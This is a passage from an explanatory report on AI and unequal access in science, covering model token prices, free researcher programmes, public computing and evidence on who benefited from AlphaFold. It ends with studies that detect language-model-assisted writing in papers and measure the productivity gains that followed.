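Wages also affect whether a model is good value, because tokens cost roughly the same everywhere but statisticians' salaries vary. If a statistician earns $100,000 a year in the rich country and $10,000 in the poor one, the $17,512 bill is less than a fifth of a year's salary in the rich country and nearly twice a year's salary in the poor one. Where salaries are low, a laboratory may do better to hire a statistician if it can find one, though trained people are often scarce there.

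### Why cheaper tokens can mean larger bills

Prices for most kinds of model have fallen quickly. The starting point for the Opus models is an older version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, from September 2025, and the starting point for OpenAI's models is its August 2026 rates.

| Model family | Earlier price, in / out | Later price, in / out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | $15 / $75 (Opus 4.1) | $4 / $20 (Opus 5.5) | −73% |
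| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 (Fable 5.1) | $8 / $40 (Fable 5.2) | −20% |
| OpenAI Sol | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6) | −50% |
| OpenAI Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 (GPT-5.6) | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6) | −50% / −58% |

The newer models are also better, so the price of a given level of ability has fallen faster than the table shows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which agents carry out research tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% at $10 and $50 per million tokens, while Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% at $4 and $20. A scientist satisfied with the older model could get slightly better results for 60% less per token. These are the company's own tests, but the price gap is large enough that small errors in the scores would not matter much.

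Spending can still rise when tokens get cheaper, because people use them for bigger jobs. In September 2025, a question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000 cost about 10 cents on Opus 4.1. A 100-step run on Opus 5.5 costs $3.98. A scientist who used to ask one question and now hands the whole analysis to an agent pays 38 times as much, even though each token is 73% cheaper. That may be a bargain, since the agent does far more for her, but her grant has to cover the total.

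Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of the job. A thousand subagents that each used as many tokens as the one-hour session above would cost $1,000 in tokens on Fable 5.2, or $12.50 on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model. Much of the skill in using agents cheaply is knowing which parts of a job a weaker model can do, and a beginner may not know this.

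### The token divide

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access to AI. The worry makes sense for science. If results depend on how many tokens a laboratory can buy, a rich laboratory can use the best model, let it work longer and try more ideas, while a poor one has to ration its questions. Lower prices help both, but the rich laboratory may buy more tokens.

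The price data give little support to this at the bottom of the market. Suppose the ecologist wants to sort 10,000 abstracts by topic, using 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens for each. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, and at that rate the job would cost 30 cents with Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 would cost $24. Simple, repetitive work now costs almost nothing if the cheap model is good enough.

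The evidence is stronger for the best models. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-5.6 models, the cheaper tiers fell in price, but Astra launched at two and a half times the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol, as CloudZero points out. OpenAI's most expensive flagship model cost 20 times as much per input token as its cheapest in August, and 100 times as much in September. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, however, costs about half what Opus 4.1 did a year earlier, so the best models have not become more expensive everywhere, though they still cost far more than the rest.

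Discounts for requests that can wait help poor laboratories less than they could. For its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI takes 30% off if a request can wait up to two hours and 40% if it can wait up to eight, which could save a good deal for a laboratory with more time than money. But Anthropic does not offer its half-price rate for the agent sessions it hosts, and poor laboratories most need a discount on long agent tasks.

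CloudZero quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as advising buyers to look at the price of a completed task instead of the price of a token. That is sensible, but the answer depends on wages. Suppose a scientist spends an hour checking every run and starts again if it has failed. The expected cost of one success is then

(cost of a run + cost of an hour's checking) / success rate

If we treat scores on Terminal-Bench-Science as success rates and use the costs of the long run above, Opus 5.5 succeeds 58.7% of the time at $3.98 a run, and Fable 5.2 succeeds 74.6% of the time at $5.98. Suppose each run takes an hour to check. If that hour costs $30, a success costs about $58 with Opus and $48 with Fable. At $3 an hour, Opus is slightly cheaper, at $11.89 per success compared with $12.04 for Fable. The two break even at about $3.40 an hour. This generously assumes that checking catches every failure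 and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Still, it suggests that laboratories with low wages could have good reason to choose weaker models, even without a hard budget limit.

The prices don't measure how much science the extra tokens produce. The first competent analysis of a dataset is worth a lot to someone who had none, but the fiftieth is probably worth much less. If returns fall off quickly, a large gap in tokens could lead to only a small gap in discoveries. The gap in tokens would matter most in work where more attempts keep helping, such as searching for a proof or designing a protein.

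### Is computing the scarce resource?

Scientists who want to train a model, or run a large one themselves, need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. In *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Musser, Gelles and colleagues found that researchers more often felt short of talented people or good data than of computing. This challenged the long-held assumption that a shortage of GPUs was what held academics back. However, the survey appeared months after ChatGPT, when many AI projects were small by today's standards.

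A year later, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three or less out of five. The paper also found that a modest academic machine with four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the total fell from 192 GPU-days to 72. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, 72 GPU-days would cost about $3,500. Academics could therefore train more than many of them thought, but slowly, and only models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

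The two studies do not really conflict, because a researcher can be unhappy with her computers and still need a good colleague more. Both surveyed people who build AI, whereas most scientists only want to use it. The ecologist does not need a GPU to talk to Claude, and ordinary statistical programs need very little computing. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month to run code written by Anthropic's models, then charges five cents an hour.

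The newer surveys by Google and OpenAI point to laboratory work and the time it takes to check answers as other constraints. But both companies mostly heard from people who already had a good model, so neither survey can show that access is no longer a problem.

Only about 5% of AI researchers in Africa are often said to have enough computing power. The figure appears to come from a 2024 article by the United Nations Development Programme, which drew on Zindi, a platform where data scientists, many of them African, compete to solve problems. It therefore describes AI practitioners in one online community, not African scientists in general, and "enough" means enough for their machine learning work. A chemist in Nairobi who wants help with a regression may have no GPU and not need one, while a neighbour who wants to train a Swahili speech model could be unable to do so without one.

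### Free accounts and credits

Companies have started to pay for some scientists' access. OpenAI announced the largest programme on 29 July 2026, promising free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Successful applicants got GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the company's best model at the time, and could invite up to four collaborators. The programme is part of OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million to outside research.

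By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications. Each could cover up to five people, so together they could have filled up to 65,000 seats, and OpenAI used a lottery to allocate the first 10,000. If every winner had brought four collaborators, only 2,000 groups would have got in, or about 15% of the applicants.

In November OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 researchers, but new grants provide ChatGPT Plus instead of the ChatGPT Pro offered in the pilot. Each new grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that most people in the pilot would have stayed within the limits of Plus, and that the change lets it reach more teams. At list prices, a full group in the pilot received subscriptions worth $500 to $1,000 a month, depending on the Pro plan counted, while a full group now receives $60 worth.

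OpenAI's reasoning is fair in that, if most people never reach the limit, three Plus accounts help more scientists than one Pro account. But those who would have reached it are presumably running long analyses, the work that a laboratory without a specialist might most want to hand over. The new grants widen access to chat more than to heavy use of agents.

The programme's geographical reach is also uneven. EconoTimes reports that 20,000 researchers in 33 countries have joined so far. Under the current rules, applicants must work at an eligible academic institution in what OpenAI calls a "supported country", a term the rules do not define. They must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years. Eligible fields range from biology and chemistry to computer science, engineering and mathematics, but exclude the social sciences. Doctoral students and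 colleagues in fields such as economics can join only if an eligible researcher with a grant and a spare seat invites them.

Other offers are smaller or aimed at different people. In August, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for one year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to universities and nonprofit research institutions worldwide, and a single scientist can sign up without a group. That makes it a better fit for someone at a conservation charity, though it has only a twentieth as many places as OpenAI is aiming for.

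Credits pay for metered tokens, so they suit heavier users. Anthropic has given them to selected projects since May 2025, at first mostly in biology. By October it had supported hundreds of projects and formed partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). OpenAI has a similar scheme that offers up to $1,000 for 12 months, according to a reply in the company's user forum (*Waiver or Discount for Using ChatGPT requested*). At the prices above, $1,000 would buy about 67 of the long runs on GPT-6 Astra. That is enough for one careful project, but the heavy-use laboratory would spend it in less than four working days.

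This access costs the companies less than the list prices imply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, argues that OpenAI can afford the giveaway because it has made its models cheaper to run. The companies also benefit. OpenAI may study how the scientists use their accounts, although by default it does not train models on their data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) suggests that free seats could help it sell to universities. Scientists can still benefit from the offer, but it is probably best seen as partly a research grant and partly a sales promotion.

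### Public computing

Governments pay for access differently, by sharing out time on large computers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing, data and models, and US-based researchers apply to use them. The European Union and its partner countries run supercomputers together through EuroHPC, which by late 2025 had chosen 19 sites for "AI Factories" that combine computers with technical support. South Africa's national Centre for High Performance Computing, in Cape Town, serves the country's own researchers. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders backed a plan for a $60 billion AI fund, which does not yet provide access to computing.

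These schemes help most with the third kind of cost. A group that wants to train a protein model or run a large open-weight model on confidential patient records may need one. The ecologist with 500 rows of data does not, because her laptop could finish the analysis quickly, whereas using a scheme would mean writing a proposal, waiting for a decision and learning how to submit jobs to a shared computer. Public schemes could serve people like her by buying tokens or subscriptions in bulk, and the American pilot's use of donated models is a step in that direction.

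Most public computers serve researchers in the countries whose taxpayers fund them. This is understandable, but it means scientists in countries without a public computing programme depend more on what companies choose to give away.

### When the free year ends

OpenAI's new seats last for up to 12 months, and everyone in a group shares the same end date, so a collaborator who joins in the tenth month gets two months. Anthropic's seats also last a year. It is less clear what happens when the seats expire. OpenAI has not set out a price for academic groups once their grants run out, though it renews ordinary promotions of ChatGPT Plus at the standard price unless the user cancels.

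At the usual price, keeping three Plus seats would cost $720 a year. The American laboratory in the example would spend 0.3% of its budget on that and could carry on as before. The laboratory with $5,000 would spend 14%. It might well keep one seat to share, or go back to the free version, just when its members had learned to rely on the better one. By then they may also have built their code and habits around one company's product, which makes it harder to switch to a cheaper supplier.

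Grant schedules make the end of free access harder to manage, because research grants often run for three years or more and scientists usually fix the budget before the work begins. A group that started a three-year project in 2026 with free accounts may have budgeted nothing for access in 2027. Falling prices would help, since a model as good as the one it loses may cost much less a year later. They would help less if the group had moved from asking questions to running agents, because its bill would then depend mainly on how many tokens it needed.

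## Who gained from AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 has no such end date. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, published the code in July 2021 along with a database of predictions, which anyone can use online without applying or paying. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, came with tighter restrictions. AlphaFold 2 appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, so researchers have had time to study who benefited. It also does one well-defined job, which makes its effects easier to trace than a chatbot's.

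### What a protein structure used to cost

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape determines what the protein does and which drugs could attach to it. The order of the amino acids is cheap to determine because it can be read from the organism's DNA, but biologists tried for half a century to predict the shape from that order without success. Databases now hold hundreds of millions of sequences, while experiments have revealed the shapes of only about 130,000 proteins.

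Most of those experiments used X-ray crystallography. A team had to produce and purify the protein, crystallise it, take the crystals to a powerful X-ray source and work out the protein's shape from how the crystals scattered the beam. This could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) cites $250,000 for a soluble human protein and $1 million for one in a cell membrane. Attempts often failed. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that an American programme designed to solve structures in bulk finished fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

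AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms and looks for statistical patterns that show which amino acids are probably close together in the folded protein. With enough of these patterns, only a few shapes remain possible. In the field's prediction contest, the winning team's average score rarely passed 40 out of 100 until 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which the judges regarded as about as good as an experiment.

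The database opened with 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein, and had more than 200 million a year later. For most proteins, researchers could then get a first structure by searching a website instead of spending a six-figure sum.

AlphaFold's predictions do not fully replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite a close comparison of about 100 structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default state, but a biologist may want to know what it looks like with a drug attached. The database left out viral proteins for safety reasons, so researchers working on Lassa virus would have to run the program themselves. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* that this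 takes an expensive GPU with a lot of memory.

### How many people use it

The only user numbers for AlphaFold come from Google. Google DeepMind's *Solving an extinction mystery* puts the number of users at more than 2 million researchers in over 190 countries, including over 600,000 in low- and middle-income countries. In *AI is transforming science*, Manyika and Hassabis (2026), both senior executives at Google, raised the total to more than 3 million, with more than a third in low- and middle-income countries.

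These numbers show that access is wide, but they are weak evidence of how much users gained. Someone who once looked up a single protein presumably counts as much as a laboratory that uses the database every day. The World Bank's "low- and middle-income" grouping at the time ranged from Burundi to China, so the third of users in that group could include very few in the poorest countries. DeepMind's claim that the database has saved "up to 1 billion" years of research deserves even more caution. It works out at about five years for each of 200 million structures, most of which nobody would have tried to solve by experiment.

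### Lower-ranked universities gained ground

Divakaruni and colleagues asked whether AlphaFold helped universities outside the elite publish in the best journals. They studied 17 top journals in biology and general science, and the 500 universities with the highest citation scores in biomedicine before AlphaFold. They split the universities into four groups that had each published about a quarter of the papers in those journals from 2013 to 2018. Publishing is so concentrated that the first group has only 12 universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, while the last has 364, ranked 137th to 500th.

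The groups' shares were steady until 2018. In structural biology, the field that works out protein shapes, the lowest group's share then rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% in two years and reached 30% by 2023. The shares of the top two groups each fell to around 22%. In other protein research, the shares stayed steady until AlphaFold 2 appeared, and then the lowest group's share rose from 26% to 30% in two years.

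For comparison, Divakaruni and colleagues looked at papers on other subjects in the same 17 journals and at protein papers in less prestigious journals. The shares did not change in either group.

They also ran a regression on yearly data from 2013 to 2023. Leaving out some details, it was

log(1 + papers) = university effect + year effect + *β* × (in this group, after 2018) + controls

The university and year effects are fixed effects like those described earlier, so *β* measures how much a group's output changed after 2018 relative to the change in the top 12. A second regression used each university's share of the papers as the outcome instead. The table shows the results for all protein research, converted to percentages.

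| Group | Papers, *β* | Change in papers relative to the top 12 | Change in share relative to the top 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 36 universities | 0.19 | +21% | +6% |
| Next 88 | 0.31 | +36% | +14% |
| Last 364 | 0.47 | +60% | +23% |

The lower a group started, the more it gained, as expected from a levelling effect. But Divakaruni and colleagues overstate the gain when they write that the average university in the last group "nearly doubled" its papers. A coefficient of 0.47 means an increase of e^0.47 − 1, or 60%. Even the 60% is uncertain. These universities averaged only 0.8 structural-biology papers a year in the top journals, so many must have had years with none, and with such small counts the "1 +" in the formula strongly affects the result. The 23% is more believable, since a rise from 24% to 30% is a 25% increase.

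The lowest group's share of structural-biology papers rose from 24% to 30%, but that does not necessarily mean it published more such papers. The 17 journals published about 4,000 articles in 2013, a quarter of them in structural biology, and 2,800 in 2024, a tenth of them in structural biology. Structural-biology papers therefore fell from about 1,000 to 280. Applying the group's shares to those totals gives very roughly 240 papers in 2013 and 84 in 2024. The group did better than the top universities, but either the field was shrinking in these journals or the database had started to label it differently.

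### Did AlphaFold cause the shift?

In structural biology, nearly five of the six percentage points came by 2020, before anyone outside DeepMind could use AlphaFold 2. The only event in 2018 was the first version's win in the contest, and DeepMind did not publish its *Nature* paper on that version until January 2020. By Divakaruni and colleagues' own count, the proportion of papers using AlphaFold or similar tools stayed low for three years and rose sharply only after the database opened. It is hard to see how a tool that so few people used could have affected so many papers.

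The abstract of a later version of *AI-qualizing Science* reports a gain of up to five percentage points "within two years of AlphaFold's public release". In the earlier version, the five-point rise in structural biology followed the 2018 contest, not the free release.

Cryo-electron microscopy may also have helped these universities. It images frozen proteins without needing crystals, and it improved greatly during the 2010s. The microscopes cost millions of dollars, but they could have spread beyond the richest universities around that time. The comparison with papers on other subjects would not separate this effect from AlphaFold's, because both would mainly affect protein research.

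The comparison with less prestigious journals is also weaker evidence than it seems. A free protein structure is as useful for a paper in an ordinary journal as for one in *Nature*, so if AlphaFold helped lower-ranked universities in general, one might expect their share of papers in ordinary journals to change too. Their best work may have moved up to the top journals, but the shares alone cannot show that.

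The evidence from other protein research is better. The shift there came after the free release, and by the last year of data the two lower groups were writing about 64% of the papers that used AlphaFold. Their gains across protein research as a whole also hold when only first and last authors are counted. Those authors normally did most of the work or led the project, so these universities were not just adding names to papers led by top-ranked universities. The later version reports that they also came to depend less on top-ranked partners. AlphaFold probably helped them, but it accounts for only part of the change in shares.

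Even the lowest group in the study is fairly privileged. A university ranked 400th in the world for biomedical citations has laboratories, doctoral students and probably a reliable power supply. The study has no data on the thousands of universities ranked below 500th.

AlphaFold may have widened the gaps between individual scientists even if it helped lower-ranked universities catch up with higher-ranked ones. Hill and Stein summarise a 2026 study by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and that this widened the citation gap between them and less-cited colleagues.

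### The gap between countries

A separate comparison of countries used the publication database OpenAlex to find life-science papers from 2019 to 2025 that mention AlphaFold or cite one of its main papers. By 2025, 152 countries and regions had produced at least one such paper, but low-income countries typically started about 21 months later than high-income ones. Countries that already spent heavily on research and published a lot also stayed at the centre of the international co-authorship network.

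Part of the 21-month delay comes from differences in how many papers countries publish. Suppose 1% of papers in every country use AlphaFold. A country that publishes 1,000 life-science papers a month would have about ten AlphaFold papers in the first month, while a country that publishes five a month would wait an average of 20 months for its first. The second country would look like a late adopter even if its scientists were just as quick to use the tool.

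It is therefore better to compare each country's AlphaFold papers with its total output. The study's counts, which divide each paper among its authors' countries, make this possible.

| Country | AlphaFold-related papers | All life-science papers | AlphaFold-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,929 | 594,686 | 1.33% |
| China | 4,430 | 599,361 | 0.74% |
| India | 854 | 143,240 | 0.60% |
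| Brazil | 221 | 54,413 | 0.41% |
| Egypt | 55 | 24,208 | 0.23% |
| Kenya | 3.4 | 1,894 | 0.18% |
| Nigeria | 14 | 11,715 | 0.12% |

At the American rate, Nigeria would have published about 156 AlphaFold-related papers instead of 14. Some of the difference may come from what scientists in each country study, since a survey of antibiotic use, for example, doesn't require protein structures. The data also credit South Sudan with 11.7 papers and North Korea with 8.5, both more than Kenya, which suggests that OpenAlex assigns some authors to the wrong country. But a few such errors could not explain a tenfold gap.

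The study also found that adoption speeds up sharply once a country's centrality in the network passes a threshold, and only 16 of 77 countries were above it. This finding may be partly circular because the study measures centrality using AlphaFold papers with foreign co-authors. A country that publishes many AlphaFold papers will tend to look central for that reason alone.

### Why universities caught up and countries did not

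The two findings are compatible because they cover different people. Divakaruni and colleagues measured how papers were shared among 500 universities, so a university outside the list could go from no papers to ten without changing their results. The gains they found could have gone entirely to universities such as mid-ranked ones in Germany or South Korea while most of Africa fell further behind.

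There is also a practical reason to expect this pattern. AlphaFold removes one constraint, the cost of a first structure. A university ranked 300th may have had good biologists, working freezers and a budget for chemicals but no easy access to crystallography, so a free structure provides what it lacked. A laboratory in a poor country, like the reagent-limited one in the earlier example, may also lack the chemicals, the equipment and someone who can interpret the prediction.

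Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption*, also describe a persistent gap between open access and "open utility", meaning whether people can do anything useful with a tool they are free to use. DeepMind's own analysis of citations shows that researchers in low- and middle-income countries remain underrepresented among those who build and apply such tools. Magaña and colleagues attribute this to long-standing differences in computing, training and institutional funding, and call for sustained investment in all three. Several of them helped build AlphaFold or its database, so they have no obvious motive to play down its benefits. The article is an argument, though, and does not measure how much each shortage matters.

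Training is the easiest of these to supply. Nji (2026), in *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology*, reports that the charity he co-founded, BioStruct-Africa, taught 20 researchers to use AlphaFold in 2024 and 100 in 2025. It hopes to train 100 a year for a decade. A thousand structural biologists would be a big change for a continent with very few, if they stay, but the training also makes them easier for laboratories abroad to hire. *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* warns that without better laboratories, funding and policy, efforts to build up the field will keep losing people to other countries.

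### What happened to experiments

Hill and Stein found no sign that predictions had replaced experiments up to early 2024, a change that would have reduced the advantage of laboratories with expensive equipment. They counted the experimental structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, and saw no fall after July 2021. Scientists were not just finishing old projects, since over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release.

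Experimentalists use the predictions to speed up their work. The usual way to turn X-ray data into a structure is molecular replacement, which starts from the known shape of a similar protein. This used to work only if somebody had already solved the structure of a close enough relative, but now a prediction can serve as the starting shape. Among proteins with no known relative, the use of molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points from just under 50%. The predictions complement experiments here, because they save time only for teams that already have crystals and access to an X-ray source.

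Biologists who use structures without solving any themselves probably gained more. Hill and Stein compared about 547,000 proteins before and after the release. Only 8% already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added far more to what people knew about the rest. Research on these previously unsolved proteins, excluding papers on structures themselves, rose by 16–25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35–40% by 2024. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which strengthens the case that it caused the increase.

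These are relative gains from a low base. Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had at least nine times as many papers as the average unsolved one. If a solved protein had nine papers and an unsolved one had one, a 25% increase for the unsolved protein would add a quarter of a paper.

In one of Hill and Stein's examples, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, which led the team to suspect that it joined with two other proteins to recognise Bouncer. Further experiments confirmed this. A group without zebrafish or a laboratory could have obtained the same prediction for free but could not have tested it.

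Drug research shows no comparable change. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step towards a drug, and found no significant increase for proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. The estimate is imprecise, and pharmaceutical companies keep much of this work secret. It may also be too early to see an effect, because before anyone looks for a drug, biologists have to show that a protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals.

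### Compared with other advances

Some of these gains might follow any good new method. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) tested this in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, written for the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. They compared people who built on AlphaFold 2 with people who built on other recent advances in structural biology, only some of which used AI, and measured both groups against ordinary structural biology.

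Scientists who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, a larger gain than for the other advances. Individual researchers published 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more, and patents were 23–34% more likely to cite their work. Both of these gains were about the same as for the other advances. AlphaFold therefore stands out in experimental structural biology but looks more like an ordinary successful method elsewhere.

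Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. They also treat citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it.

A gain of 45–49% can be consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of deposits hardly changed. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If the teams behind those structures would have produced a third fewer without AlphaFold 2, total deposits would have risen by only about 7%. Hill and Stein could easily have missed a rise of that size among normal fluctuations.

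### Did attention move to little-studied proteins?

A tool that learns from past research could draw scientists towards subjects they already know well, or it could make unfamiliar subjects less risky to study. Small laboratories would gain more from the second effect, because they have a better chance with a protein that no large group is working on.

Sun and colleagues found that AlphaFold made unfamiliar proteins more attractive. They called a new structure novel if nobody had previously solved a protein with a similar sequence. The proportion of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence and in papers that cite it. Sun and colleagues also estimated a 29% relative increase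 in research on understudied human genes among papers that use structures. The share of papers on these genes had been falling and only levelled off, so most of that increase must come from comparing the share with what it would have been if the decline had continued.

Mohnen and Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion about experiments. They followed about 530,000 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts poorly. For a protein with a fully usable prediction, structure deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that were solved for the first time tended to be close relatives of solved ones. Scientists produced more structures of familiar proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer from new protein families.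 That could limit future AI models, which will learn from these experiments.

Each team has a plausible explanation for its result. In Sun and colleagues' model, what matters is the ratio

*r* = chance of success with the prediction / chance of success without it

Suppose a prediction raises the chance of solving a familiar protein's structure from 80% to 88%, and an unfamiliar protein's from 10% to 30%. The chance of success rises by a factor of 1.1 for the familiar protein and 3 for the unfamiliar one, so unfamiliar proteins become relatively more attractive. Mohnen and Gans add that a prediction makes the first experiment less valuable, because the prediction already provides much of what that experiment would have shown. A laboratory may then prefer to accept the predicted shape and study how the protein moves or what binds to it.

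The two studies also use different comparisons. Sun and colleagues mostly compare the whole field before and after 2021, so other changes around that time could affect their result. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other in the same years, so they would miss any increase in first structures that was equally large for well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. Whether experimentalists moved into new areas is unsettled. There is better evidence that biologists who use structures paid more attention to neglected proteins, because Hill and Stein found this and so did Sun and colleagues.

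### Working with computer scientists

AlphaFold has led structural biologists to collaborate only slightly more with computer scientists, even though many biologists lack the skills to run it. Zhao and colleagues compared 692 structural biologists who published with AlphaFold after 2020 with 2,822 who did not. AlphaFold raised the proportion of computer scientists among its users' collaborators by 0.48 percentage points, or about one extra person in every 200. It had no measurable effect on collaboration with other disciplines.

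Even this small effect weakened between 2022 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues think simpler versions, better tutorials and a web-based tool made it easier for biologists to use AlphaFold without help. If so, the weakening is good news for laboratories with no computer scientist to ask. The data cannot confirm this explanation, because they show who wrote papers together, not who needed help and could not find it.

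Biologists could use AlphaFold without a programmer, but those developing competing prediction methods needed one. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli of academic groups that were already working on protein prediction when the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. The groups run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists.

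## Who gains from language models in writing and feedback

AlphaFold gave biologists a first protein structure, which many of them had lacked. Language models could give scientists in every field fluent English and critical feedback on their drafts, which are also unevenly available.

Most high-impact journals publish in English, so a chemist whose first language is Korean or Portuguese has to spend extra time on each paper, pay a translator or editor, or both. She might gain more from a model than a native speaker would, because writing can take up a larger share of her project time. Suppose that share is 40% for her and 20% for the native speaker. If a model halves the writing time, she finishes a project 1.25 times as fast as before, and the native speaker 1.11 times as fast.

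Good feedback is scarce too. A professor at a famous university can show a draft to colleagues who referee for her target journal, while someone at a small college may first learn of a flaw from a rejection letter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback therefore both improves science and preserves its inequalities. A chatbot will criticise anyone's draft within minutes, although its comments may be generic or wrong.

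### Detecting a model's words

Most studies of who benefits have no record of who used a model, so they infer it from word frequencies. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, took thousands of abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. This gave them one set of word frequencies for human writing and one for the model's. They then treated every later abstract as a mixture of the two:

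*P*(sentence) = (1 − *α*) × *P*(sentence if human) + *α* × *P*(sentence if model)

Here *α* is the share of model-written sentences, and the method picks the value that makes the observed words most likely. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of the model's. If it appears in 2.8% of the sentences in a large set of papers, the best estimate is that the model wrote 20% of those sentences, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. In practice the method uses many words at once. It works much better on a large set of papers than on a single abstract of eight sentences, but the study had to classify single abstracts. It counted an abstract as model-assisted if *α* was above 0.1.

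*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) used a simpler test. It started with 65 words that other researchers had linked to chatbots, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. An author counted as a chatbot user if these words made up a larger share of her titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before.

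Both tests make mistakes. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, applied the mixture method to biomedical papers and estimated that 4–6% of sentences from 2021 and 2022 were model-written, when hardly any scientists were writing with a language model. The tests also miss people who heavily edit the model's text. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) notes that native speakers may be better at removing a model's odd phrases, and Filimonovic and colleagues warn that commercial detectors often flag non-native writing as AI-generated. Both errors would make non-native speakers look like heavier users than they are.

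False alarms in the tests can also make language models appear to raise productivity. If each human-written abstract has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, someone who posts two papers has about a 10% chance of being labelled a user, and someone who posts ten has about a 40% chance. Productive authors would then be more likely to be labelled users, even if the model had no effect on their output.

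Still, the labels contain some real information. Filimonovic and colleagues also measured how varied each author's vocabulary was, without using their list of marker words. The labelled authors and a matched comparison group had nearly identical scores in 2022, but by 2025 the labelled authors' scores had risen by 10% relative to the comparison group's.

### More preprints after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They left out the main AI fields, which were growing quickly for other reasons. They measured how authors' monthly output changed after their first model-assisted abstract, and compared this with the output of authors who had none.

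| Repository | All adopters | Asian names, Asian institutions | Caucasian names, English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computer science) | +36% | +43% | +24% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | +53% | +89% | +40% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | +60% | +89% | +46% |

The 43% figure is uncertain because a caption in the same paper gives 38% for that group and 43% for authors with East Asian names regardless of location. Either way, the authors who probably found English hardest gained most in all three repositories.

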